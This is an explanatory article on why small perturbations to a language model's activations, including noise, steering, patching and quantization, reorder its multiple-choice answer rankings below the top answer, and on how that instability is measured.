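# Why small changes to a language model's activations reorder its multiple-choice answers, and how that instability is measured

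## What does it mean to rank the answers, and to perturb the activations?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because a fixed list of options makes the answers easy to mark. The model computes a score for each option, and the scores put the options in order from most to least likely. This order is called the answer ranking, and the first option in it is the top answer.

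To produce these scores, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations, which researchers can alter mid-computation. A small alteration sometimes changes the top answer. It can also reorder only the lower-ranked options, which is easy to miss because accuracy, the usual measure of performance, depends on the top answer alone.

### From a question to four scores

A multiple-choice prompt might ask "Which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere?", list the options A. Oxygen, B. Nitrogen, C. Carbon dioxide and D. Argon, and end with "Answer:". The model first splits this text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. For example, Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then uses a lookup table to turn each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers.

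The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector (Raj, 2026, *How Far Can You Steer?*). Each layer adds to the vector at each position twice, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in detail in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. First, an attention block gathers information only from the same position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector. A feed-forward block then processes each position separately and adds its output. Each position therefore carries a running total, called the residual stream. Its value at one position and one layer is a hidden state. Many papers call this an "activation", and some also use that word for a block's output before it is added.

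The answer comes from the last position of the prompt, just after "Answer:". By then the attention blocks have had 32 opportunities to bring information about the question and the options to that position. The model rescales the last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix (the "unembedding" matrix), which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. The result for a token *v* is its logit,

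z_v = h · u_v,

where h is the rescaled hidden state and u_v is the token's column. Of the many thousands of logits, only the four for the letters A to D matter for the question. These are the option logits.

Suppose they are 17.0 for A, 18.1 for B, 16.5 for C and 16.1 for D. The softmax function turns them into option probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / [exp(z_A) + exp(z_B) + exp(z_C) + exp(z_D)].

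That gives 0.20 for A, 0.60 for B, 0.12 for C and 0.08 for D. A larger logit always yields a larger probability, so the logits and probabilities give the same ranking: B, A, C, D. The probabilities are calculated over the four letters only, so they don't show how much probability the model gave to other tokens, which may well be a large share of the total.

Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, used this pipeline on 8,398 questions, running each question through the layers once and generating no text.

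The margin between two options is the difference between their logits. Unless stated otherwise, "margin" refers to the best and second-best options, here 18.1 − 17.0 = 1.1. It also equals the log of the ratio of their probabilities, ln(0.60/0.20) = 1.1, because the common denominator cancels. Khan and T compute the margin from the probabilities, while *HiFA4* (2026), a study of 4-bit arithmetic, computes it from the logits. Four options form six pairs, and the signs of the six margins determine the ranking. A large margin between the top two options doesn't guarantee large margins between the other pairs, and here carbon dioxide and argon are only 0.4 apart.

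### Why accuracy depends on the top answer alone

A benchmark's answer key identifies the correct option but doesn't rank the others, so it can't be used to mark the rest of a model's ranking. According to *Metrics*, part of the documentation for lm-evaluation-harness, a common program for running benchmarks, a question earns 1 if the highest-scoring option is correct and 0 otherwise. Four options can be ranked in 24 orders, and the six with nitrogen first all earn the same mark.

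Measures finer than accuracy do not recover the order of the options either. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compare accuracy with the softmax probability of the correct option, which changes smoothly where accuracy jumps but ignores how the remaining probability is spread over the wrong options. The Brier score, which the same documentation defines, sums the squared differences between all the option probabilities and a perfect answer (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others). But the sum stays the same if two wrong options, such as oxygen and argon, exchange their probabilities. Measuring the order of the wrong options therefore requires keeping each option's score and ranking the options by it.

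### Scoring by letter and scoring by text

The pipeline above scores the options by letter. The alternative is to score their full text, which many papers call cloze scoring. The prompt then contains the question and no list of options. The evaluator appends "Oxygen" to it, then "Nitrogen", and so on, and sums the log-probabilities that the model gives to each option's tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts longer options such as "Carbon dioxide" at a disadvantage. To correct for this, some evaluators divide the sum by the option's number of characters. Others subtract the option's log-probability without the question, since some phrases are common whatever the question is. The same model can rank the options differently under each correction. Qian and colleagues also describe a hybrid, in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator scores their text.

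*Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) argues that text scoring conflates how likely an option is as an answer with how likely its wording is. Letter scoring lets the model compare the options directly, but the model must connect each answer with its letter, and many models favour certain letters or positions regardless of which answer is there.

The choice of scoring rule can decide the result of a perturbation experiment. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, used both letter scoring and text scoring on the same questions in eight models with fewer than two billion parameters, before and after storing the models in fewer bits. They measured accuracy, which depends only on the top answer. The changes in accuracy under the two methods had a correlation of 0.10,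 though it could have reached about 0.77 given the measurement noise. In one model, on one set of 2,000 questions, 4-bit storage raised accuracy by 9.8 points under a version of text scoring and lowered it by 13.6 points under letter scoring. A claim that a perturbation reorders the answers is therefore incomplete unless it includes the scoring rule.

A third method is to let the model write its reply and read the choice from that. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that the written choice differed from the letter with the highest first-token probability on 10% to 57% of questions, depending on the model. They tested four chat models that are now old, and the gap may be a different size in current ones. The more relevant limitation here is that a written reply normally names one option and doesn't rank the others.

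Letter scoring makes it easier to study perturbed activations. All four scores come from a single hidden state, so one edit to that state affects them all. Under text scoring, each option has its own tokens and therefore its own hidden states.

### Ways of changing an activation

A perturbation is any change to the hidden states, whether deliberate or a side effect. Five kinds recur in the literature.

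Gaussian noise adds an independent random number to each coordinate of a vector. Dropout sets each coordinate to zero with some probability *p* and multiplies the others by 1/(1 − *p*), so that the average stays the same. Neither method has a preferred direction. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) apply both to the outputs of the attention and feed-forward blocks.

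Raj studies a method called contrastive activation addition, which uses a steering vector to change a model's behaviour. The researcher collects hidden states for pairs of opposite answers, one showing a behaviour such as flattery and one not. The steering vector is the average difference between the two groups. The researcher multiplies it by a coefficient α and adds the result to the residual stream, which pushes the model towards the behaviour, or away from it if α is negative.

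Activation patching replaces a hidden state with one from another prompt. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with three runs. In the first, the model is given a sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location and outputs "Paris". In the second, it is given a sentence about the Colosseum's location and outputs "Rome". The third run repeats the Colosseum sentence but replaces the hidden state at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that state carried information about the city.

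Quantization stores the model's numbers in fewer bits. Khan and T simulate a simple version for the weights, the parameters that the model learned in training. They split the weights into groups, divide each group's range into evenly spaced levels (16 at 4 bits) and round every weight to the nearest level. Changing the weights changes the activations they produce. Some schemes also round the activations directly, including the 8-bit scheme but not the 4-bit scheme that Abbas and colleagues test. Ordinary users are more likely to meet quantization than any other perturbation, because people quantize models for practical reasons rather than to disturb their answers.

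### How large is a small perturbation?

Papers report the size of an added vector mainly as either the standard deviation σ of the noise in each coordinate or the vector's length as a share of the hidden state's length. A noise vector with *d* coordinates has a length of about σ√*d*, so with 4,096 coordinates and σ = 0.01 the length is about 0.64. This is 10% of the hidden state's length if that length is 6.4, and 1% if it is 64.

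The share is better for comparisons because the typical length of a hidden state varies with the layer and the model. The results of Fornasiere and colleagues show how little σ means by itself. Noise at σ = 0.10 had no visible effect on whether Qwen3-32B could tell which of two sentences they had disturbed, but Llama 3.1 8B began to fail easy comprehension questions once σ rose above 0.010. (Both tests recorded only the top answer.) Raj therefore multiplies the steering vector by α and divides the length of the result by the average length of the residual stream at that layer. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) scales the added vector to the length of each individual hidden state. For noise, *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026) sets σ to a fraction ρ of the root mean square of the hidden state's coordinates. That root mean square is the hidden state's length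 divided by √*d*, so the noise is about ρ times as long as the hidden state, which makes ρ approximately equal to the share.

No threshold separates small perturbations from large ones. In *NoisyCoconut*, Jerge and Evans (2026) add noise to a hidden state to get several lines of reasoning from one model. They want the noise large enough to make these lines diverge and small enough to keep the text coherent. Fornasiere and colleagues set their upper limit at the last strength they tried before accuracy on the easy comprehension questions fell below 95%. Accuracy depends only on the top answer, so a perturbation can be small in this sense and still reorder all the answers below it. Patching and quantization fit the scale less well. The size of a patch depends on how much two hidden states differ, and papers on quantization usually report the number of bits without measuring the resulting change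 in the activations. The direction of a change matters as well as its size, because it determines which options gain on which others.

### Three outcomes

With made-up numbers for the question about the atmosphere, a perturbation can end in one of three ways:

| | A. Oxygen | B. Nitrogen | C. Carbon dioxide | D. Argon | Ranking | Margin | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.08 | B, A, C, D | 1.10 | 1 |
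| The top answer changes | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 | A, B, C, D | 0.10 | 0 |
| Only the order below it changes | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.16 | 0.10 | B, C, A, D | 1.34 | 1 |
| The probabilities move, the order stays | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.12 | B, A, C, D | 0.55 | 1 |

Researchers call a change in the top answer a flip, and the flip rate is the share of questions whose top answer changes. Flips can leave average accuracy almost unchanged. When Khan and T compared an 8-bit copy of the small model Qwen3-0.6B with the 16-bit original, 5.0% of the top answers differed, but accuracy fell only from 49.6% to 49.5%. About as many answers had become right as had become wrong, and a change from one wrong option to another does not affect accuracy.

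Reordering below the top answer changes neither accuracy nor the flip rate, and the margin doesn't reliably reveal it either. In the table, the margin grows from 1.10 to 1.34 while carbon dioxide overtakes oxygen, so a researcher who recorded only the margin would conclude that the answer had become more secure. In the case where the probabilities move but the order stays the same, the margin falls by half. *HiFA4* reports a shift of this general type. On questions that the model answered correctly at both 16 bits and 4 bits, the plain 4-bit version had smaller margins. Whether the lower options changed places is unknown, because the comparison covered only the top two logits. Most published experiments have a similar limit. They record flips or margins, so "stable answers" in their conclusions means stable top answers.

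Ranking the options within a question also differs from ranking models on a leaderboard, though the stability of either is called rank stability and measured with the same statistics. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) tested 12 models under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method, and one model that came 11th under the standard combination came first under another. Qian and colleagues found two evaluation setups that put six models in nearly opposite orders, with a Kendall's tau of −0.6 (a measure of agreement that runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse). Both studies ranked whole models by scores averaged over many questions, and neither changed the activations. A leaderboard can stay the same while the options are reordered within thousands of questions, provided that the top answers do not change.

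## Why can the order change while the top answer stays the same?

Under letter scoring, all the option logits are computed from one vector, the rescaled hidden state h at the end of the prompt. A perturbation moves h. A tiny move can swap two lower options whose logits are nearly equal, but the top answer changes only if h moves far enough for another option's logit to exceed the top one's.

### A boundary plane for every pair

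Let w_i be the column of the output matrix that belongs to option i's letter (the earlier formula called such a column u_v). The gap between two options is then

z_i − z_j = (w_i − w_j) · h.

The gap is zero wherever h is perpendicular to w_i − w_j. These points form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a plane when h has thousands of coordinates. Option i ranks above option j on one side of this boundary and below j on the other.

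Moving h by a vector δ changes the gap by (w_i − w_j) · δ. The most efficient move heads straight for the plane, and each unit of its length changes the gap by ||w_i − w_j||, the distance between the two columns. The distance from h to the plane is therefore

|z_i − z_j| / ||w_i − w_j||.

The plane where two answers' logits are equal is far from h when the gap between those logits is wide. It is also far when the two answers' columns in the output matrix are similar, because any move of h then shifts both logits by nearly the same amount. *DeepFool* (2015), a paper on fooling image classifiers, uses this distance to find the smallest change that alters a classifier's decision. Only the planes between the top class and the other classes matter for that purpose.

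Suppose the logits for the question about the atmosphere are 6.0 for nitrogen, 2.1 for oxygen, 2.0 for carbon dioxide and 0.5 for argon, and every two columns are 1.5 apart. The probabilities are about 0.959, 0.019, 0.018 and 0.004. The hidden state is 3.9/1.5 = 2.6 from the plane where oxygen ties with nitrogen, but only 0.1/1.5 = 0.067 from the plane where carbon dioxide ties with oxygen. Relative to nitrogen, the shortest move to the nearer plane lowers oxygen by 0.05 and raises carbon dioxide by 0.05. Nitrogen's margin over the runner-up grows slightly, from 3.90 to 3.95.

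The six pairs of options give six planes, which divide the space of hidden states into regions, one for each ranking. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) describes this arrangement for output layers in general. All 24 orders of four options have a region if the hidden state has at least three dimensions, but only 12 do if it has two. Language models have far more than three dimensions, but still too few to allow every ranking of a whole vocabulary, where the tokens outnumber the dimensions. Even so, Grivas and colleagues found that only 13 of 150 models had tokens that could never come first, and all 13 were translation models.

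Three of the six planes separate nitrogen from another option. The other three divide nitrogen's territory into six regions, one for each order of the remaining options. When h moves between these regions, the order changes but the top answer stays the same. With ten options there are 45 planes, and the 36 that don't involve the top answer divide its territory into 362,880 regions.

As h moves, the first options to swap are always neighbours in the ranking, because an option has to pass the ones in between before it can reach a more distant one. A four-option ranking has three pairs of neighbours, and only one pair includes the top answer. With ten options, it is one of nine. A near tie therefore has more places to occur below the top answer than at it, although the lower gaps aren't necessarily smaller. With logits of 6.0, 5.9, 2.0 and 0.5, for example, the smallest gap is between the top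 two options.

### What the final normalization changes

The h in these formulas is the hidden state after the model's final normalization, whereas most perturbations act before it. Llama and Qwen models use a version called RMSNorm, which divides the raw hidden state r by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, fold the learned weights into the columns w_i. Without the constant that some models add to each logit, this leaves

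z_i = √d · (w_i · r) / ||r||,

where d is the number of coordinates. The logits now depend on the direction of r and not on its length, so doubling r changes nothing. For the same reason, the part of a small edit that points along r has almost no effect. Only the part perpendicular to r can reorder the options.

The boundary planes stay where they were, since the sign of (w_i − w_j) · r still determines which option ranks higher. The distance to a plane, however, now grows with the length of r. As a share of that length, it is

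|z_i − z_j| / (√d · ||w_i − w_j||).

With 4,096 coordinates and the numbers above, an edit directly toward the plane must be 0.1% of the hidden state's length to swap oxygen and carbon dioxide, and 4.1% to move oxygen above nitrogen. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so adding the same amount to every coordinate has no effect either.

This applies only to edits of the last hidden state, because an edit in an earlier layer still passes through later layers. It also assumes letter scoring, because if each option has its own hidden states, no single set of planes describes the order.

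### How often does random noise swap two options?

Random noise isn't aimed at any plane, so it swaps two options only some of the time. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to every coordinate of h. The change in the gap is a weighted sum of these random numbers, so it is Gaussian too, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of

σ = s · ||w_i − w_j||.

The two options swap if the noise reduces the gap by more than its original size. The probability of this is

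P(swap) = Φ(−gap/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With s = 0.2 and columns 1.5 apart, σ is 0.3, and the example gives these results:

| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | Distance to the plane | Gap/σ | Chance of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and oxygen | 3.9 | 2.60 | 13 | less than 1 in 10^38 |
| Oxygen and carbon dioxide | 0.1 | 0.067 | 0.33 | 37% |
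| Carbon dioxide and argon | 1.5 | 1.00 | 5 | about 3 in 10 million |

Over 1,000 runs of this question with fresh noise, the top answer would never flip and would always be correct, but about 370 of the rankings would differ from the original. With half as much noise, oxygen and carbon dioxide would still swap places 25% of the time. Stronger noise could never raise the swap rate above 50%, because noise is as likely to widen the gap between two answers as to narrow it.

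This noise is large in total length, at about 20% of the length of h, whose coordinates have a root mean square of 1 once the learned weights are in the columns. But its length of about 12.8 is spread over 4,096 perpendicular directions, so its typical component along any one of them is only 0.2. An edit aimed along a single direction can therefore be much shorter and still move h as far in that direction. Zhang and colleagues found a similar contrast on four-option questions in which a sensor reading contradicted a user's claim. Edits guided by their geometric analysis flipped 80.2% of the wrong top answers, compared with fewer than 0.4% for random edits. They did not report the order of the other options.

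Some papers model the noise as acting on the logits instead. *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (2025) starts from independent noise on each logit, with standard deviation τ. The difference between two logits then has a standard deviation of τ√2, and the flip probability is Φ(−gap/(τ√2)). This formula is wrong for noise on the hidden state, because all the logits come from the same noisy vector and partly move together. If each column in the example has a length of 3, each logit has a standard deviation of 0.6, but the gap between two of them has a standard deviation of only 0.3. Treating the logits as independent would give 0.85 for the gap and a swap rate of 45% instead of 37%.

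Estimating σ from the changes in the gap itself is safer. *The Vulnerability Window* (2026) does this for choices between two replies. The formula fits the flips in six quantized reward models (models that score replies), but it predicts too few flips in two of six tests with other models as judges.

In practice, σ depends on the perturbation. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports a typical error of about 0.026 per logit when the same model runs at a different numerical precision. If these errors were independent, they would swap oxygen and carbon dioxide only 0.3% of the time. That study tracked the top token during text generation and found that the margin distinguished the steps where the token flipped, while the size of the error inside the model did not.

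Across a set of questions, the swap rate depends on how many gaps are close to zero. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) averages the flip probability over the gaps between the top two tokens. For weak noise, this average approaches ρ(0) · σ/√(2π), or about 0.4 · ρ(0) · σ, where σ is again the standard deviation of the change in the gap and ρ(0) is the density of gaps just above zero.

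The same algebra applies to the second and third options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the top margins and 25% of the gaps between second and third place are below 0.5, spread evenly over that range. Noise with σ = 0.1 would then flip the top answer on 0.4% of the questions and swap the second and third options on 2%. The geometry doesn't determine whether small gaps are more common lower in the ranking in real models, so that has to be measured.

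### Changing the confidence without changing the order

Some changes inside a model alter all the option probabilities without changing the ranking. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies every gap between logits by that number, so no gap changes sign. Halving the logits in the example changes the probabilities to 0.745, 0.106, 0.101 and 0.048. Nitrogen loses more than a fifth of its probability, but the order is still nitrogen, oxygen, carbon dioxide, argon. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither the probabilities nor the order.

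A neuron is a single unit of a feed-forward block that adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes a group of neurons in the last layer, called entropy neurons, whose vectors are long but point mostly in directions that the output matrix maps to almost zero. These neurons hardly change any logit directly, but they lengthen the hidden state. The final normalization then divides everything by a larger number, which shrinks all the logits together. This makes the model less confident, with little effect on the ranking of the tokens.

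One of the strongest such neurons in GPT-2 Small seems to act as a hedge. It slightly worsens the model's correct predictions but prevents very large errors when the model is confidently wrong. On repeated text, holding the neuron's activity down to an average level reduced the entropy of the predictions (how widely the probability is spread) by up to 70%.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tests the mechanism more directly. Switching off any of three entropy neurons worsened the original GPT-2 Medium's predictions but had no effect in a version retrained to work without LayerNorm.

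Rescaling explained about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia and Gemma models. The rest of their effect could change the order. The experiments measured prediction error and entropy, so the claim about ranking is inferred from the mechanism rather than from a count of reordered tokens.

A drop in a model's confidence doesn't necessarily make its ranking easier to disturb. An ideal entropy neuron, for example, has a vector parallel to all the boundary planes, so it lengthens the raw hidden state without moving it closer to any of them. The logit gaps shrink, but noise of a given absolute size in the raw hidden state swaps the options exactly as often as before. Noise added after the normalization would swap them more often, because the gaps there are smaller.

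*Confidence Regulation Neurons* also identifies token frequency neurons, which change confidence by moving the predictions towards or away from token frequencies in the training text. They add different amounts to different logits, depending on how common each token is, so they can reorder the options. In the example, carbon dioxide and oxygen would swap places if the logit for carbon dioxide's letter rose by 0.15 relative to the logit for oxygen's.

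One such neuron in Pythia 410M brings the model's predictions closer to the token frequencies in the training data by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model otherwise predicts common tokens too often. The study did not test answer letters.

Changing the hidden state can alter predictions even in directions that the output matrix amplifies very little. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested ten models by changing the final hidden state within the 5% of directions that the output matrix amplifies least. These changes moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average they altered the predicted probabilities several times as much.

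Xu's explanation is that the leading candidates often differ along these directions. After "She poured the milk into the", the tokens "cup" and "glass" may both be likely, and a small change in the difference between their scores can reverse their order even though scores across the vocabulary as a whole barely change. Depending on the model, only 47% to 68% of the documents showed a larger change in the probabilities than random changes produced. The effect persisted when Xu let the normalization respond to the change, as it does in normal use.

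This fits the geometry of the planes. A change affects the order of options i and j only through its component along w_i − w_j, however little it moves the other logits. But Xu measured changes in the probabilities, which gives little weight to the lower-ranked options. For small changes, each pair's weight is proportional to the product of its two probabilities. In the example, the nitrogen–oxygen pair has 55 times the weight of the oxygen–carbon dioxide pair.

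### The Token Constraint Bound

The same imbalance affects a measure designed specifically for the stability of predictions. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, propose the Token Constraint Bound, which is meant to capture how large a change of the final hidden state the top prediction can withstand. (The paper appeared at the ICLR 2026 conference as *How Stable Is the Next Token?*.)

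The derivation starts from the Jacobian J, a table of how fast each token's probability changes as each coordinate of h changes. For a small edit δ, the change in the list of probabilities is approximately Jδ, and its length is at most ||J|| · ||δ||, where ||J|| is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries. To keep the change in the probabilities below a tolerance ε, it is enough to keep the edit shorter than ε/||J||. Working out ||J|| gives

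δ_TCB = ε / √(Σ_i p_i² · ||w_i − μ||²),

where the sum covers the whole vocabulary, p_i is a token's probability and μ is the average of the columns, weighted by those probabilities. The bound is high if the tokens with substantial probability have similar columns, or if one token has nearly all the probability.

Liu and colleagues tested the bound mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. In one simulation, they kept the probabilities fixed and moved the columns of the ten strongest competitors either halfway towards the top token's column or the same distance away from it. For 90% of the prompts, the bound rose when the columns moved closer and fell when they moved away, as the formula predicts.

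Researchers also used the bound to choose better prompts. On a set of ambiguous questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, these prompts raised the average bound from 1,983 to 2,734 and accuracy from 40% to 70%. Worst-case accuracy under small changes to the prompt rose from 15% to 30%. In another comparison, choosing prompts by both accuracy and the bound gave a worst-case accuracy of 65%, compared with 40% for prompts chosen to make the correct answer as probable as possible.

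The bound can be high even when the answer is wrong. Adding an irrelevant remark to an arithmetic problem reduced accuracy from 100% to 0% and raised the bound from 8.2 to 47. With a different prompt, the model gave a wrong answer with a bound of about 49,000.

These experiments recorded accuracy, the margin and the spread of the probabilities, so their results apply at most to the top answer. They varied the prompts and the output columns but did not perturb the hidden state, so they don't show whether answers flip at the perturbation size that the bound suggests.

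The bound's literal size is hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues set the tolerance ε to 1 throughout and recommend comparing values instead of reading them as distances. A tolerance of 1 is not small, because two lists of probabilities can be at most about 1.41 apart. If only the four letters have any probability, the bound for the example is 15.9, but an edit of length 2.6 is enough to make oxygen as likely as nitrogen.

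The bound is uninformative about the lower ranks at any tolerance. It limits the total change in the probabilities, and options with low probabilities can change places with little total change. For example, oxygen and carbon dioxide can swap probabilities with a total change of 0.003. Such options also barely affect the formula because their weights, p_i², are so small. Liu and colleagues show that when one token dominates, the formula reduces to the other tokens' distances from the top token's column. It then has no term for the distance between the second and third tokens.

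If oxygen moves from 2.1 to 2.3 in the example and carbon dioxide from 2.0 to 1.75, their gap widens from 0.10 to 0.55. With the same noise as before, the chance of a swap falls from 37% to 3%. However, the bound also falls, from 15.9 to 15.5, which would suggest that the prediction had become slightly less stable.

The bound also tends to be high when the probabilities are spread out. Across 309 varied prompts, it had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of tokens sharing the probability and −0.40 with the margin. If *n* tokens share the probability equally and their columns are evenly spaced, the bound grows roughly as √*n*. But those tokens are then tied, so even a tiny edit can reorder them. The bound rose with the margin only among 360 prompts selected for high confidence, where the correlation was 0.62.

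The distance to the nearest boundary plane between neighbouring answers would be a more suitable measure for the whole ranking. For each pair of neighbours, this distance is the gap divided by the distance between their columns. The smallest in the example is 0.067, between oxygen and carbon dioxide. The corresponding distance for the top answer is 2.6, and reporting both would show where the ranking is vulnerable.

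### Why small changes in the scores cause jumps in the ranking

The logits change smoothly with h, so a small edit changes them only a little. Ranks are whole numbers, and they jump when two logits cross. For example, oxygen stays in second place while its lead over carbon dioxide shrinks from 0.1 to 0.001, then drops to third as soon as the lead becomes negative.

Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, show that stable scores do not guarantee a stable order. In their example, one item receives 51% of the votes and another 49%, and removing a single voter swaps the two figures. The order reverses even though the scores barely change. They remove a data point rather than change a hidden state, but their argument concerns only the step from scores to ranks, so it applies equally to option logits.

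Theories of ranking often avoid the problem by assuming a minimum gap between the items. Liang and colleagues object that real data often violate this assumption. For example, many of the top-rated films on Netflix have almost the same average rating. A model's output layer doesn't enforce a minimum gap between wrong answers either. Liang and colleagues instead report several possible rankings when the scores are too close to separate.

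Because ranks change in jumps, Kendall's tau doesn't show how close the options were before they swapped. In a four-option question, a swap between neighbours reverses one of the six pairs and lowers tau from 1 to 0.67, whether their scores were 0.001 apart or 3 apart. The first swap needs almost no perturbation, while the second needs a large one. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to record the original gap and the size of the perturbation along with the change in rank.

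## How does an edit in an earlier layer reach the answer scores?

When researchers edit an earlier layer, the remaining layers can lengthen, shrink or rotate the edit, or carry it to other token positions, before the model computes any scores. An edit that points toward the boundary plane between oxygen and carbon dioxide in layer 10 may point in another direction by layer 32.

### The first-order account

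The simplest prediction assumes that the effect of an edit is proportional to its size. Treat the margin m between two options as a function of the hidden state at one layer and position. Its gradient g is a vector with one entry per coordinate, and each entry gives the rate at which the margin grows as that coordinate grows. For a small edit δ,

change in m ≈ g · δ.

After the final normalization, g is w_i − w_j and the formula is exact. In earlier layers, one backward pass through the model (the procedure that training also uses) yields g. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies this formula as a substitute for activation patching that takes less compute. Patching requires a separate run for every component, whereas one backward pass gives an estimate for all of them.

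In the atmosphere example, oxygen leads carbon dioxide by 0.1 and nitrogen leads oxygen by 3.9. If g · δ is −0.15 for the first gap and −0.4 for the second, the formula predicts gaps of −0.05 and 3.5, so carbon dioxide overtakes oxygen and nitrogen stays first. Four gradients, one for each option logit, would be enough to predict the whole ranking.

The gradient depends on the layer because each layer transforms the edit. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) expresses the effect of one layer on a tiny edit as a matrix,

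J = I + ∂f/∂h,

where f is what the layer adds to the residual stream. The identity matrix I passes the edit on unchanged, and the second term is the layer's own response to it. To follow an edit through several layers, one multiplies their matrices, and small effects compound. If each of 30 layers lengthened an edit by 5%, it would end up 4.3 times as long. If each shortened it by 5%, about a fifth would remain. (With a prompt of many tokens, the full calculation must also include the paths through attention to other positions.)

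The linear estimate works well over short distances. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026), the matrix for a single layer predicted the layer's response to small edits with an error of about 5%. Over many layers, the size of the disturbance can still be nearly proportional to the size of the edit. *Chaos in reason* (2026) followed small disturbances that grew in the first layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few. In the middle layers, their size was proportional to the initial size raised to the power 0.993, and an exponent of 1 would mean exact proportionality.

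A linear estimate can even predict changes in the top choice. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) added small random changes to a model's weights, and the first-order shift in the logits reproduced 89.7% of the resulting changes in the most likely token. But these were changes to weights, and they were much smaller than the edits researchers make when they patch or steer activations.

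### Where the linear estimate goes wrong

For larger edits, the gradient itself changes along the way. Zhang and Wang write the error of the estimate as

½ δᵀHδ + a remainder,

where H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the hidden state moves. Doubling the edit doubles the estimate but quadruples the first part of the error. When that part is about as large as the estimate, even the sign is unreliable, and the formula may predict that an option gains on another when it actually loses ground.

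Zhang and Wang found that the error in estimating an edit's effect comes mainly from the layers downstream of the edited component, rather than from local sources such as the bend in a neuron's activation function. The curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the estimate with the local curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. Computing the curvature of the whole path, in five steps along the edit, reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama 3.1 8B. They measured the output as a single number, such as a logit difference, so the method applies to margins, but they did not rank answer options.

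The errors are also uneven. In a test on GPT-2 in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), four components accounted for 80% of the total error. Normalization seems to contribute little to the error, even though it divides by a length that the edit changes. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared GPT-2 Small with a version retrained to work without LayerNorm, and the linear estimate was hardly more accurate in the retrained version.

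A modest error can make the prediction wrong about the order of the lower options. If the gap between oxygen and carbon dioxide is 0.1 and the estimated change is −0.15, the prediction is that they swap places. But if curvature adds 0.08 to that change, the gap only shrinks to 0.03 and the two options keep their order. The same error would not affect nitrogen's first place, because nitrogen leads by 3.9.

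### Layers that absorb small edits

The downstream layers make the response to an edit nonlinear in a systematic way. In several experiments, the response stayed small until the edit reached a certain size and then grew quickly.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took pairs of prompts such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". Just after the first layer, they replaced the first prompt's hidden state at the last position with a blend of the two prompts' states, and shifted the blend from the first state to the second in small steps. The final hidden state hardly changed at first, jumped near the middle, then hardly changed again. The logit difference between the two prompts' top predictions followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts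 stable regions.

Pairs of prompts with nearly the same meaning ("a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust") gave an almost straight line in the smallest model, which suggests that both prompts lay in the same region. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jump was sharper in larger models and later in training, while models with random weights showed almost no jump. Models therefore seem to learn stable regions. The team saw similar behaviour in several other model families but named Gemma as an exception.

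Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later did find the flat stretches in Gemma-2-9B and five other models, in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They rotated a hidden state in an early layer towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the state in the second-to-last layer moved. Their plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which that movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they set the threshold at half the smaller of the two directions' largest responses.

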